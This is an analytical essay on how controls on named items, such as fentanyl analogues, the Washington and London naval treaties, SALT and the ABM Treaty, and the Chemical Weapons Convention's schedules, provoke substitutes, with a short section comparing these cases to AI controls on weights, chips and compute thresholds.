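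*Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers reports from laboratories working with police and federal agents. In 2016 and 2017, these laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with analogues not listed by name. In 2018 and 2019, they reported 787, a fall of 89 percent.

Most of this fall comes from a change in what the figures included. Shortly before the class-wide order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so they no longer counted as unlisted. Laboratories reported 5,065 encounters with those 11 in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852, about 17 percent below the earlier figure.

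The fall in new analogues is better evidence that the order worked. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after. None of the 12 became common, and together they had less than a quarter as many reports as one earlier analogue had in 2016 and 2017. Traffickers seem to have lost interest in inventing new versions, which is what a class-wide rule should achieve. GAO did not try to determine the cause, because there were only two years of data and too many other possible influences, including a similar Chinese law.

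Many traffickers probably went back to ordinary fentanyl. US health officials found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving analogues fell. Later sentencing figures fit this pattern, although they also depend on whom prosecutors choose to charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal sentences for fentanyl trafficking rose from 895 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,639 in fiscal year 2024, while those for analogues rose from 126 to 348. If the class-wide order did have the effect officials claimed, it shifted the problem from substitution to evasion, since ordinary fentanyl was already controlled.

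Suppliers also moved. China introduced its own class-wide control in May 2019. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in fiscal year 2018, and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. GAO could not say how much of this change the Chinese law caused, partly because seizures from China had begun to fall well before it took effect.

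The class-wide order had drawbacks that a list of named substances avoids. It may cover thousands of substances, some of which could turn out to be harmless or medically useful. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups worried that people could get long sentences for possessing something harmless. Researchers complained about the paperwork, although the DEA approved all 28 who applied to study the substances.

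US law also has a rule based on function. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if it has a substantially similar structure and a similar actual or intended effect. The rule needs no update when a new drug appears, but each side can bring experts to argue about the similarity, and two juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same substance. Some prosecutors told GAO that they avoided such cases. The class-wide order made convictions easier by removing the question of effect, which its critics disliked.

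Congress made class-wide control of fentanyl analogues permanent in 2025. By then, drug markets had another substitute, nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids from a different chemical family. A definition based on fentanyl's structure does not cover them, no matter how many variations of fentanyl it includes. Their appearance doesn't prove that the fentanyl rules caused people to switch.

Midgette and Reuter (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, give a reason for caution about what any such rule achieves. They found that US overdose deaths had roughly doubled every eight years for four decades, even as the drugs in use changed. Fentanyl largely replaced heroin because it was cheaper and more potent, yet the rise in deaths that followed looks statistically like a continuation of the existing trend. Deaths did fall sharply in 2024, and the earlier rise might have been steeper without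 drug controls. Still, the number of deaths is a closer measure of the harm drug laws are meant to prevent than the number of new analogues, and the two can move in different directions.

### Whether one weapon replaces another

People often call chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". If the phrase is accurate, preventing a country from getting nuclear weapons might push it towards chemical or biological ones. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang tested this idea in 2014 with data on nearly every country from 1945 to 2000.

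The researchers estimated how likely a country was to start a weapons programme in a given year, depending on what other weapons it had or wanted. Countries with chemical weapons were about 38 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons as countries without them (a hazard ratio of about 38). The ratio was still about 23 after the researchers allowed for wealth, land borders, nuclear-armed allies, unrest and membership of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were also more likely to start pursuing chemical ones. At this stage the weapons looked like complements, with some governments wanting several kinds.

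Countries with nuclear weapons, by contrast, had almost no chance of starting a chemical or biological programme. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear weapons satisfied the demand for the other two.

Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, argues that this conclusion comes from a statistical mistake. Most nuclear powers had acquired chemical weapons before nuclear ones. The analysis excluded these states because they could not start a programme they already had, and leaving them out made nuclear weapons look like a replacement for chemical ones. Many of them kept their chemical weapons long after acquiring the bomb.

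The data had problems too. Horowitz and Narang relied heavily on US government allegations and counted 33 countries as having pursued chemical weapons at some point. They included Afghanistan, although one of their own sources had judged it highly unlikely that the Afghan government had any ability to wage chemical war. Poor Toulabi built a new dataset with considerably fewer programmes and repeated the analysis.

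Poor Toulabi's reanalysis also found a link from chemical to nuclear weapons. Countries with chemical weapons were about 28 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear ones, or 14 times after the same allowances. But the new estimates of whether nuclear weapons displace the others were statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Poor Toulabi's reading is more convincing because it explains why the original result appeared and agrees with what is known about the countries concerned. Both analyses rest on very few cases, however. In the original data, only six countries had ever pursued nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time.

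Neither version can show what would happen if a treaty removed one option. A country surrounded by enemies may want every weapon it can get, which would make the programmes appear together even if each could easily replace the other. The airport study could get closer to an answer because the government made one kind of attack harder on a known date. The weapons data can correct an impression that a few famous cases might leave, because it includes the many countries that never started a programme. A historian who studied only the countries that did would have nothing to compare them with.

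### How far these cases resemble AI

Drug markets depend on repeated production. A laboratory that runs out of an ingredient soon has nothing to sell, which is why the 1995 crackdown worked so quickly. Using model weights does not consume them, so cutting off a developer's supplies after it has published a model will not take the model away from people who have downloaded it. A control on weights therefore has to work before publication, whereas each new batch of drugs gives the police another chance to intervene.

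Chips are a closer match for the 1995 ingredient, since few companies can make the most advanced ones and people need computing power each time they train or run a model. This suggests that a control on chips can have a large effect for a while, though it is harder to guess how long. Building a competitive chip industry takes years, whereas finding another chemical supplier took months, but a buyer can also use older chips or rent time on someone else's.

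The fentanyl analogues have more in common with AI models. Developers can cheaply adapt existing models, so an order that names two of them, as the Commerce Department's did in June 2026, may leave regulators adding one variant after another to the list. A compute threshold avoids this by covering a whole class of models. But training compute is a much rougher guide to what a model can do than chemical structure is to a drug's effects, where similar structure is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of similar effects. A rule based on the Analogue Act would judge models by their capabilities and would probably lead to the same disputes between experts.

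Terrorism is also a useful comparison because attackers choose among methods, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A criminal who loses access to a good model could hire a skilled hacker or turn to ordinary fraud. Any estimate of the harm that an AI control prevents should subtract the harm from these alternatives as well as from other models. A study like Enders and Sandler's isn't possible for the worst harms that officials fear from AI, because those harms have not happened and there is no AI equivalent of twenty years of quarterly attack counts.

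These studies are least informative about governments, which can pay far more for a poor substitute than a drug dealer or a terrorist group can, and can spend years developing a better one.

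## Treaties that limited named weapons: naval and missile cases

Several twentieth-century treaties limited weapons by name or by measurement, and governments usually kept arming in ways the text did not restrict. It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused, because navies and missile designers had often started work on the supposed substitutes before anyone signed.

### The Washington Treaty and the 10,000-ton cruiser

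In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid an expensive race in battleships. The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited each new battleship or battle cruiser to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited the total tonnage of these ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had their own totals. Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

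Navies were soon building cruisers up to both limits. Cruisers were medium-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and raided or protected merchant shipping. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of the new type and Japan was building or planning eight, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). The United States had authorised eight but started only two. By February 1929 its programme had grown to 23.

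The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) blamed the treaty for this, arguing that the limit had created a type of ship that no navy could then do without, although the First World War had given European navies no reason to want one. The ships were also slower than many of the light cruisers they were meant to chase and too weak to survive near battleships. According to Papers Past's *New Cruisers*, the British admiral Earl Jellicoe complained that the 10,000-ton limit had made nearly every existing British cruiser obsolete at once.

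But the US Navy had wanted such ships anyway. By 1922 it had spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the distances of the Pacific, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org. Britain had also built some large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns, which encouraged other navies to consider larger ships.

For most purposes, though, Britain wanted many small cruisers to patrol its trade routes. At the 1927 Geneva conference, it asked for 70 to 75 cruisers and strict limits on those with 8-inch guns. The treaty therefore probably changed American cruiser design very little and British design a good deal. Even without the treaty, rival American and Japanese ships might have forced Britain to make the same change a few years later.

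These cruisers replaced only part of what the treaty took away. In 1921 the General Board, a panel of senior US naval officers, had proposed a battle fleet of 1,000,000 tons, which was 475,000 more than the treaty allowed. Congress might well have refused to fund that much, so the true loss was probably smaller. Twenty-three cruisers of 10,000 tons come to 230,000 tons, and the navy would have built some of those in any case. A cruiser with 8-inch guns was also a poor match for a battleship with 16-inch guns, although *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005) finds that the treaties turned large cruisers into substitutes for battleships, especially for fighting at night.

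The aircraft carrier proved a much better substitute. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, as the blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes. Both Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators capped carrier tonnage too, but few people in 1922 expected carriers to overtake battleships. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the historian John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, endorses Kuehn's argument that the freeze on battleships left the US Navy stronger by 1941.

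### The London Treaty and the large light cruiser

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was meant to stop the race to build cruisers. *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the treaty text on NavWeaps, divides cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches, usually called heavy, and those with smaller guns, called light. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, the British Commonwealth 15 and Japan 12. The treaty also limited the tonnage of both kinds.

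The limit on heavy cruisers had some effect. Britain dropped three planned ships, and the United States agreed to complete no more than 15 of its 23 before 1936, with an option on three more, according to Papers Past's *Treaty Results*. Britain may have wanted to stop building them anyway. According to a 1931 newspaper report reprinted in Papers Past's *Hybrid Cruisers*, the navy would build no more of the type whatever the treaties allowed, because its own experts had condemned it.

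Designers responded by making light cruisers bigger. They couldn't fit larger guns, so they fitted more smaller ones, and ships of the American *Brooklyn* and Japanese *Mogami* classes each carried fifteen. Sims and colleagues note that American and Japanese "light" cruisers ended up the same size and weight as "heavy" ones.

Light cruisers with 6-inch guns were a good substitute for heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, as naval officers had expected. A 6-inch gun fired two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. In 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's main expert on arms limits, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, as Braisted recounts. The treaty let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. If a heavy cruiser weighed 10,000 tons, this made a ton of light cruiser worth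 about two-thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Jones's is for guns and the treaty's is for whole ships. On either figure, a navy that switched to light cruisers lost something but not a great deal.

After the treaty lapsed, Japan replaced the guns on the *Mogami* class with 8-inch ones, which the ships were large enough to carry. If an owner can quickly convert a substitute into the listed item, the control is much less valuable than the substitute's performance at inspection would suggest.

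The London negotiators closed one gap completely. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand). Japan began building a carrier, *Ryūjō*, that it meant to keep below that limit. The 1930 treaty redefined carriers to include any ship built only to carry aircraft, whatever its weight. Closing the gap took eight years, which was fast enough because carriers take years to build and are hard to hide.

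The system ended when Japan let the treaties expire in 1936. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, still credit it with 14 years of naval limits. Eric Edelman, a former US defence official, is less impressed. In *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a paper for the think tank CSBA, he stresses that competition moved into whatever the treaties did not limit.

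### SALT I and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. One, usually called SALT I, froze the construction of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. Each side could add launchers on submarines only by giving up older launchers. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

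The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The US Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers throughout the 1970s, but by common estimates its strategic warheads rose from about 4,000 in 1970 to 5,700 in 1972 and 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet total rose from about 1,800 to 2,500 and then 5,000 over the same years. Other counts differ by a thousand or more, mainly because they treat bombs carried by aircraft differently, but they show the same trend.

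The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the dates do not support treating its added warheads as a substitute for the launchers the agreement limited. American planners wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and a missile with three warheads was also cheaper than three missiles. SALT I did not restrict the MIRV programme.

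The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them soon afterwards, so in its case the treaty came first. But Soviet work on them was under way before the treaty, and catching up with the United States was reason enough to continue. The freeze may have made extra warheads more attractive by ruling out extra launchers, but no one can quantify that effect.

The negotiators understood the problem. The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) shows that the two sides read it as banning interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, which neither side had much interest in building. They agreed no such ban for offensive missiles, where one side already had a lead in fitting several warheads.

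Later treaties came closer to counting warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted launchers with MIRVs as a separate category. New START, signed in 2010, directly limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. But it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. CSBA points out that both sides could therefore lawfully hold more warheads than the stated limit.

Scharre and Lamberth count SALT I among the Cold War treaties that succeeded in restraining weapons. That judgment is fair for launchers, which the Soviet Union had been adding quickly. The treaty looks less successful if the harmful function is defined as the ability to destroy cities and missile silos, because both countries had far more of that ability by the end of the 1970s.

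### Agreed Statement D: a clause about substitutes

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites for missile defences, later cut to one, and banned deployment anywhere else. In 1972, these defences tracked incoming warheads with radars and fired interceptor missiles at them from launchers. Both governments expected that lasers or another technology might one day do the same job, so they included a clause about such substitutes.

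Agreed Statement D covers future systems "based on other physical principles" with components "capable of substituting for" interceptor missiles, launchers or radars. If someone created such a system, the two sides would discuss specific limits on it and then adopt them by amending the treaty. Neither side could deploy the system until they agreed, and even the lawyers who later disagreed about the clause accepted this.

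An ordinary control list allows whatever it does not mention. Statement D reversed this for deployment, so a side that invented a substitute needed the other side's consent to deploy it. Because the statement defined substitutes by what they could replace, nobody had to predict in 1972 how a future defence would work.

President Reagan wanted a missile defence that would operate partly from space, but the ABM Treaty appeared to ban even testing one. On 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new physical principles. This began a dispute over what the treaty allowed. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) sets out both readings.

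The "broad" reading came mainly from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer read that list of components as part of the definition. On that view, the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based "ABM systems" covered only 1972 technology. Statement D would then be the only limit on newer technology, and it mentions only deployment. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended this position, arguing that the text was ambiguous at best and clearly treated advanced technologies differently.

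Under the "narrow" reading, Article II defines a system by its function, and the three parts it lists describe how things stood in 1972. Testing a laser defence in space would then be illegal. Harbour finds this reading stronger, partly because the word "currently" would be pointless if the list could never change, and partly because Statement D refers to "ABM systems" based on other principles, so the term must be able to include them.

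The negotiating record also supports the narrow reading. An American draft had explicitly banned mobile "other devices" that could perform the functions of the listed parts. The Americans dropped those words after the Soviet negotiator Victor Karpov assured them, in September 1971, that the Soviet wording already covered any present or future component. His assurance is the best evidence for this reading because he was answering a direct question on the point.

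Some evidence points the other way. Soviet drafts from the same autumn defined ABM systems by their components, and Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems. Harbour's explanation is that the negotiators had already settled the question of space-based weapons and were now worried about land-based lasers and their ordinary air defences. This is plausible but requires some guesswork about what they meant.

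Part of the confusion was deliberate. American negotiators had instructions to quietly keep open the option of testing lasers at fixed sites on land. Each side also hoped to learn about the other's research without revealing its own. This problem would affect any clause on future substitutes, because the people who know most about possible substitutes are often developing them.

Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading "fully justified" but promised the programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then refused to pay for tests outside the narrow reading in fiscal years 1987 and 1988. The clause therefore survived a challenge from an administration with a strong motive to get round it, largely because Congress controlled the budget. It was never put to the harder test of a working laser defence. As Harbour acknowledges, the lack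 of tests in space before 1985 proves little, since neither country could easily have carried them out.

Existing weapons posed a different problem, because missiles built to shoot down aircraft might also stop some warheads. The treaty therefore banned testing them "in an ABM mode". The United States gave examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. By 1997 the two sides wanted a clearer limit. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, they agreed to exempt systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, provided the systems were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. They had moved from a definition based on function to numerical thresholds, because tests can measure speed but not purpose. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the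 treaty in 2002.

### "New kinds" of strategic arms

START, signed in 1991, and New START both let either country raise a suspected new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission. These clauses resemble Statement D but are much weaker. Under New START, a country could keep building and deploying the weapon while the commission discussed it.

In March 2018, President Putin announced several new nuclear delivery systems. Sarmat, a large intercontinental missile, and Avangard, a gliding warhead launched on such a missile, fitted existing categories in the New START treaty. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019 and counted it under the treaty. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, did not fit any category. The United States considered them new kinds of strategic arms, Russia disagreed, and the treaty had no way to settle the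 dispute.

According to CSBA, some American experts wanted to use the treaty's renewal in 2021 as leverage to bring such weapons under control, but the two governments extended it for five years without conditions. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

New START's limits probably did not cause these projects. Putin presented them as an answer to American missile defences, which had expanded after the United States left the ABM Treaty. If that was the real reason, the end of the ABM Treaty did more to produce the new weapons than New START did. The weapons would also be an expensive way to add warheads, since Russia could have put more warheads on ordinary missiles and bombers.

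### Range and payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, set up in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement under which member states restrict exports of missiles and their parts. Its strictest controls cover complete systems, including drones, that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram threshold was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

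Exporters have responded by designing missiles with ranges just under the limit. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres, and developed longer-range versions after India joined the regime in 2016. Buyers of the shorter-range version still got a very capable missile.

Armed drones showed the limits of a list that only some suppliers follow. The United States refused to sell its larger drones to several Middle Eastern governments, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. China, which is not a member, sold them its own. In 2020 the United States relaxed its policy for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. The regime's founders had been concerned with nuclear missiles, which were very different from these drones, so the restriction had cost American companies sales while doing little to serve its original purpose.

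### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers seemed close to practical use. In 1995 states adopted a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes, whether as their only combat function or one of several. Many armed forces could build such weapons, but none has fielded them, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

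Armed forces did have a substitute, which helps explain why the ban held. The protocol allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind people only temporarily. A dazzler can stop a soldier from aiming or a driver from approaching, which is most of what a commander would want from a blinding laser, without causing the permanent injury that states meant to prevent. Whether a substitute defeats a control therefore depends on whether it still causes the harm that led to the control. Unlike the dazzler, the large light cruiser kept nearly all the fighting power that the London Treaty was meant to limit.

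The wording may also have helped. Scharre and Lamberth argue that bans on new weapons work better when they focus on a weapon's intended use than on technical details, which drafters are bad at predicting. They cite the failure of the 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles, which did not cover the canisters Germany used in the First World War. But under a test of intent, a country could claim that its powerful laser was meant to damage sensors and blinded people only by accident.

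Scharre and Lamberth argue that for a ban to succeed, states must want it and it must be workable. Whether states want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. A ban is workable if the line is clear, states can comply and can see whether others are complying, and few enough countries need to agree. Fear that an enemy will respond in kind matters more than whether the rule is legally binding. Complicated rules can survive between two countries in peacetime, as the missile treaties did, but tend to collapse in war.

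By these criteria, blinding lasers were an easy case because the ban was narrow and armed forces gave up little. Scharre and Lamberth warn that AI is much harder because people cannot agree on what counts as AI, whereas everyone understands a rule like "no gas". They think states might still manage to limit particular military uses.

### What case histories can and cannot prove

Case histories are good at establishing the order of events. The United States tested MIRVs in 1968, before SALT I, so the treaty cannot have started the American programme. The US Navy's early cruiser designs similarly rule out a naval treaty as the simple cause of part of what followed at sea. Without the archival record of Karpov's answer, the dispute over the ABM Treaty would have been much more evenly balanced.

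A single treaty can sometimes provide a comparison too. The Washington limits applied equally to the American navy, which wanted large cruisers, and the British navy, which mostly wanted small ones. Comparing their plans gives only a rough idea of what the limits changed, because each navy was also watching the other.

The General Board's request for a million-ton fleet is the nearest thing to an estimate of what the US Navy would have built without the treaty, but its officers had good reason to ask for too much. A few cases like these are also not enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution described earlier.

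The cases are also a skewed sample, because governments tend to sign treaties about weapons they can do without. Edelman argues that Cold War agreements often ratified programmes that officials wanted for other reasons, and Scharre and Lamberth find that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. A ban followed by little substitution may therefore mean only that few people wanted the weapon. Governments usually refuse to sign when they badly want a weapon and have no good alternative, so the history of treaties contains few examples of the controls that would have mattered most.

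## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a list beside a ban on purpose

Under the naval and missile treaties, governments could usually build whatever the text left out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a list, but its ban does not depend on the list. The Convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections.

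### The ban and the schedules

The ban rests on the general purpose criterion in Article II. In the text published by the OPCW, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. Many ordinary industrial chemicals fit this definition, so whether they count as chemical weapons depends almost entirely on what the holder intends to do with them.

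Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

The condition on quantity gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government can't plausibly claim to need ten tonnes for that purpose.

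The list consists of three "schedules" of chemicals, which Article II says are for verification. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 is for weapons agents and ingredients with few or no other uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could be used as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. A state that works with Schedule 1 chemicals must describe the facility to the OPCW, report its plans each year and accept inspections. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt.

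Under the Convention, a state may hold small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical for a permitted purpose, but may not use even an unlisted chemical as a weapon. It is therefore misleading to call the schedules a list of banned chemicals, as people often do and as Kimball does in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

| | Held for a permitted purpose | Held as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | Lawful within limits, subject to declaration and inspection | Banned |
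| Not on a schedule | Lawful, usually with no routine declaration | Banned |

### How Novichoks came onto the list

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the schedules. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, those governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. Any public list draws attention to the items it names.

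A former Soviet weapons chemist later published descriptions of the agents. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011 but had no evidence to confirm what they read, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 paper for the UN disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

On 4 March 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived. That June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

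It took 27 months from the Salisbury attack to get Novichoks into Schedule 1:

- **October 2018.** Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of Novichoks.
- **November 2018.** Russia put forward a rival package of five items. Two were smaller selections from the same families, and one was a single further Novichok. Another was a separate class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. The last was a group of chemicals that some books had described as Novichoks.
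- **January and February 2019.** The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because OPCW staff had judged that the last group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.
- **April 2019.** Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to a conference of all the member states.
- **September 2019.** Russia dropped the disputed group.
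- **27 November 2019.** The conference adopted both proposals by consensus.
- **7 June 2020.** The changes took effect. They were the first since the Convention began.

The Convention banned Novichoks as weapons throughout this period. Their absence from the schedules kept them out of routine declaration and inspection, so a government could study most of them, for a permitted purpose or under cover of one, without telling the OPCW. (Kelle notes that a broad Schedule 2 entry already covered some Novichoks, but not the Salisbury agent.)

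Member states already had to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they held, listed or not, although *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Masterson, 2020) describes listing the Novichok agents as adding that duty. Listing instead added oversight of work that might be lawful. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until 2 October 2020 to declare any facility that was already working with the newly listed chemicals and would continue in 2021. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible.

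The slow process also gave states time to dismantle facilities, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a state did not have to declare a facility it had already dismantled. A month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated.

### What the new entries missed

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia. The OPCW (2020) found that his samples contained a nerve agent that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on any schedule.

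Koblentz had pointed out in September 2019 that the changes would omit agents of this type, as Masterson recounts. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding a missing family of Novichoks, apparently the one that includes the Navalny agent. They also warned that one of the new entries named a single agent when it should have named that agent's whole family.

There is little reason to think that the poisoners switched to an unlisted agent because of the new list. An assassin gains no legal protection from using an unlisted poison, and a secret weapons programme would hardly have declared a listed one. The poisoners might have hoped that an unfamiliar agent would be harder to identify, but the OPCW and laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden had all identified a nerve agent of the Novichok type within seven weeks.

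Controls on ingredients were also weak. After Salisbury, the Australia Group, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, added some Novichok ingredients to its own list. According to *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* (Alvira, 2022), a later article by Costanzi and Koblentz found that both lists concentrated on one branch of the Novichoks and neglected the branch apparently used on Navalny. *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) reports that the group also names each ingredient separately, whereas the schedules list some chemicals by family. A supplier who can't export a named ingredient may therefore be able to sell a closely related chemical.

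They propose listing more families of chemicals, much as the US fentanyl order did for drugs. A single family entry can cover a great many chemicals. According to a calculation in Kelle's paper, one Novichok family contains about 300 billion possible chemicals, almost none of which anyone has made.

Listing broad families of chemicals also wastes effort. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, Costanzi (2023) argues that some existing entries are too broad, citing inspections of textile plants because of flame retardants that seem to have no role in making nerve agents. Customs officers, who are rarely chemists, also struggle to tell whether a chemical belongs to a listed family. Costanzi and Koblentz want a searchable database that would check this for them, but none existed when Alvira wrote.

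### Chlorine in Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Convention soon afterwards and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. An international effort had destroyed the declared stockpile by January 2016.

The attacks continued after Syria joined the convention, but most of them now used chlorine. Costanzi compares the periods before and after, using figures from the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank that attributes nearly all the attacks to the Syrian government.

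| Period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to October 2013 | 38 | 1,444 | 38 |
| After Syria joined, to 2019 | 311 | 517 | 1.7 |

Ghouta accounts for most of the earlier deaths, so the first average mainly reflects a single attack. But the 311 later attacks together killed fewer than half as many people as Ghouta did. Chlorine was a substitute for sarin, but a much worse one, and Costanzi credits the destruction of the stockpile with the fall in deaths. That may give the destruction too much credit, since the course of the war also affected how often and where the government attacked. Syria also seems to have kept some weapons. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, work to clear up the old programme had led to the destruction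 of 42 munitions that August.

Syria could still obtain chlorine because towns need it to make water safe to drink. Schedule 3 does cover some widely traded chemicals, so the member states could in theory add chlorine. But they would receive a huge number of reports about waterworks and factories, none of which would show which cylinders soldiers would later take. Strictly limiting the supply would harm far more people than it protected.

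The general purpose criterion avoids this problem. A cylinder of chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if someone intends to drop it on a town. The criterion made every chlorine attack illegal, but it did not stop the attacks. Member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the Convention only in 2021, about eight years after it joined.

### What a ban on purpose needs

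In a paper for UNIDIR, Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, sees the 2019 amendment as a useful technical fix that left the main dispute over compliance unresolved. A longer list would have made no difference to what followed Navalny's poisoning. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia four questions about the poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents without answering the questions. A group of 55 states repeated the request that November, but no state demanded a "challenge inspection", the Convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected violation. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence.

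Kelle recommended that the member states reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference and make clear that it covers more than war between states. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

In February 2026, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a poison that occurs naturally in South American frogs, in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. Their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) accuses Russia of breaching both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Epibatidine is not on any schedule, but Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW laboratory, told Meduza that the general purpose criterion covers it (*Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?*, 2026).

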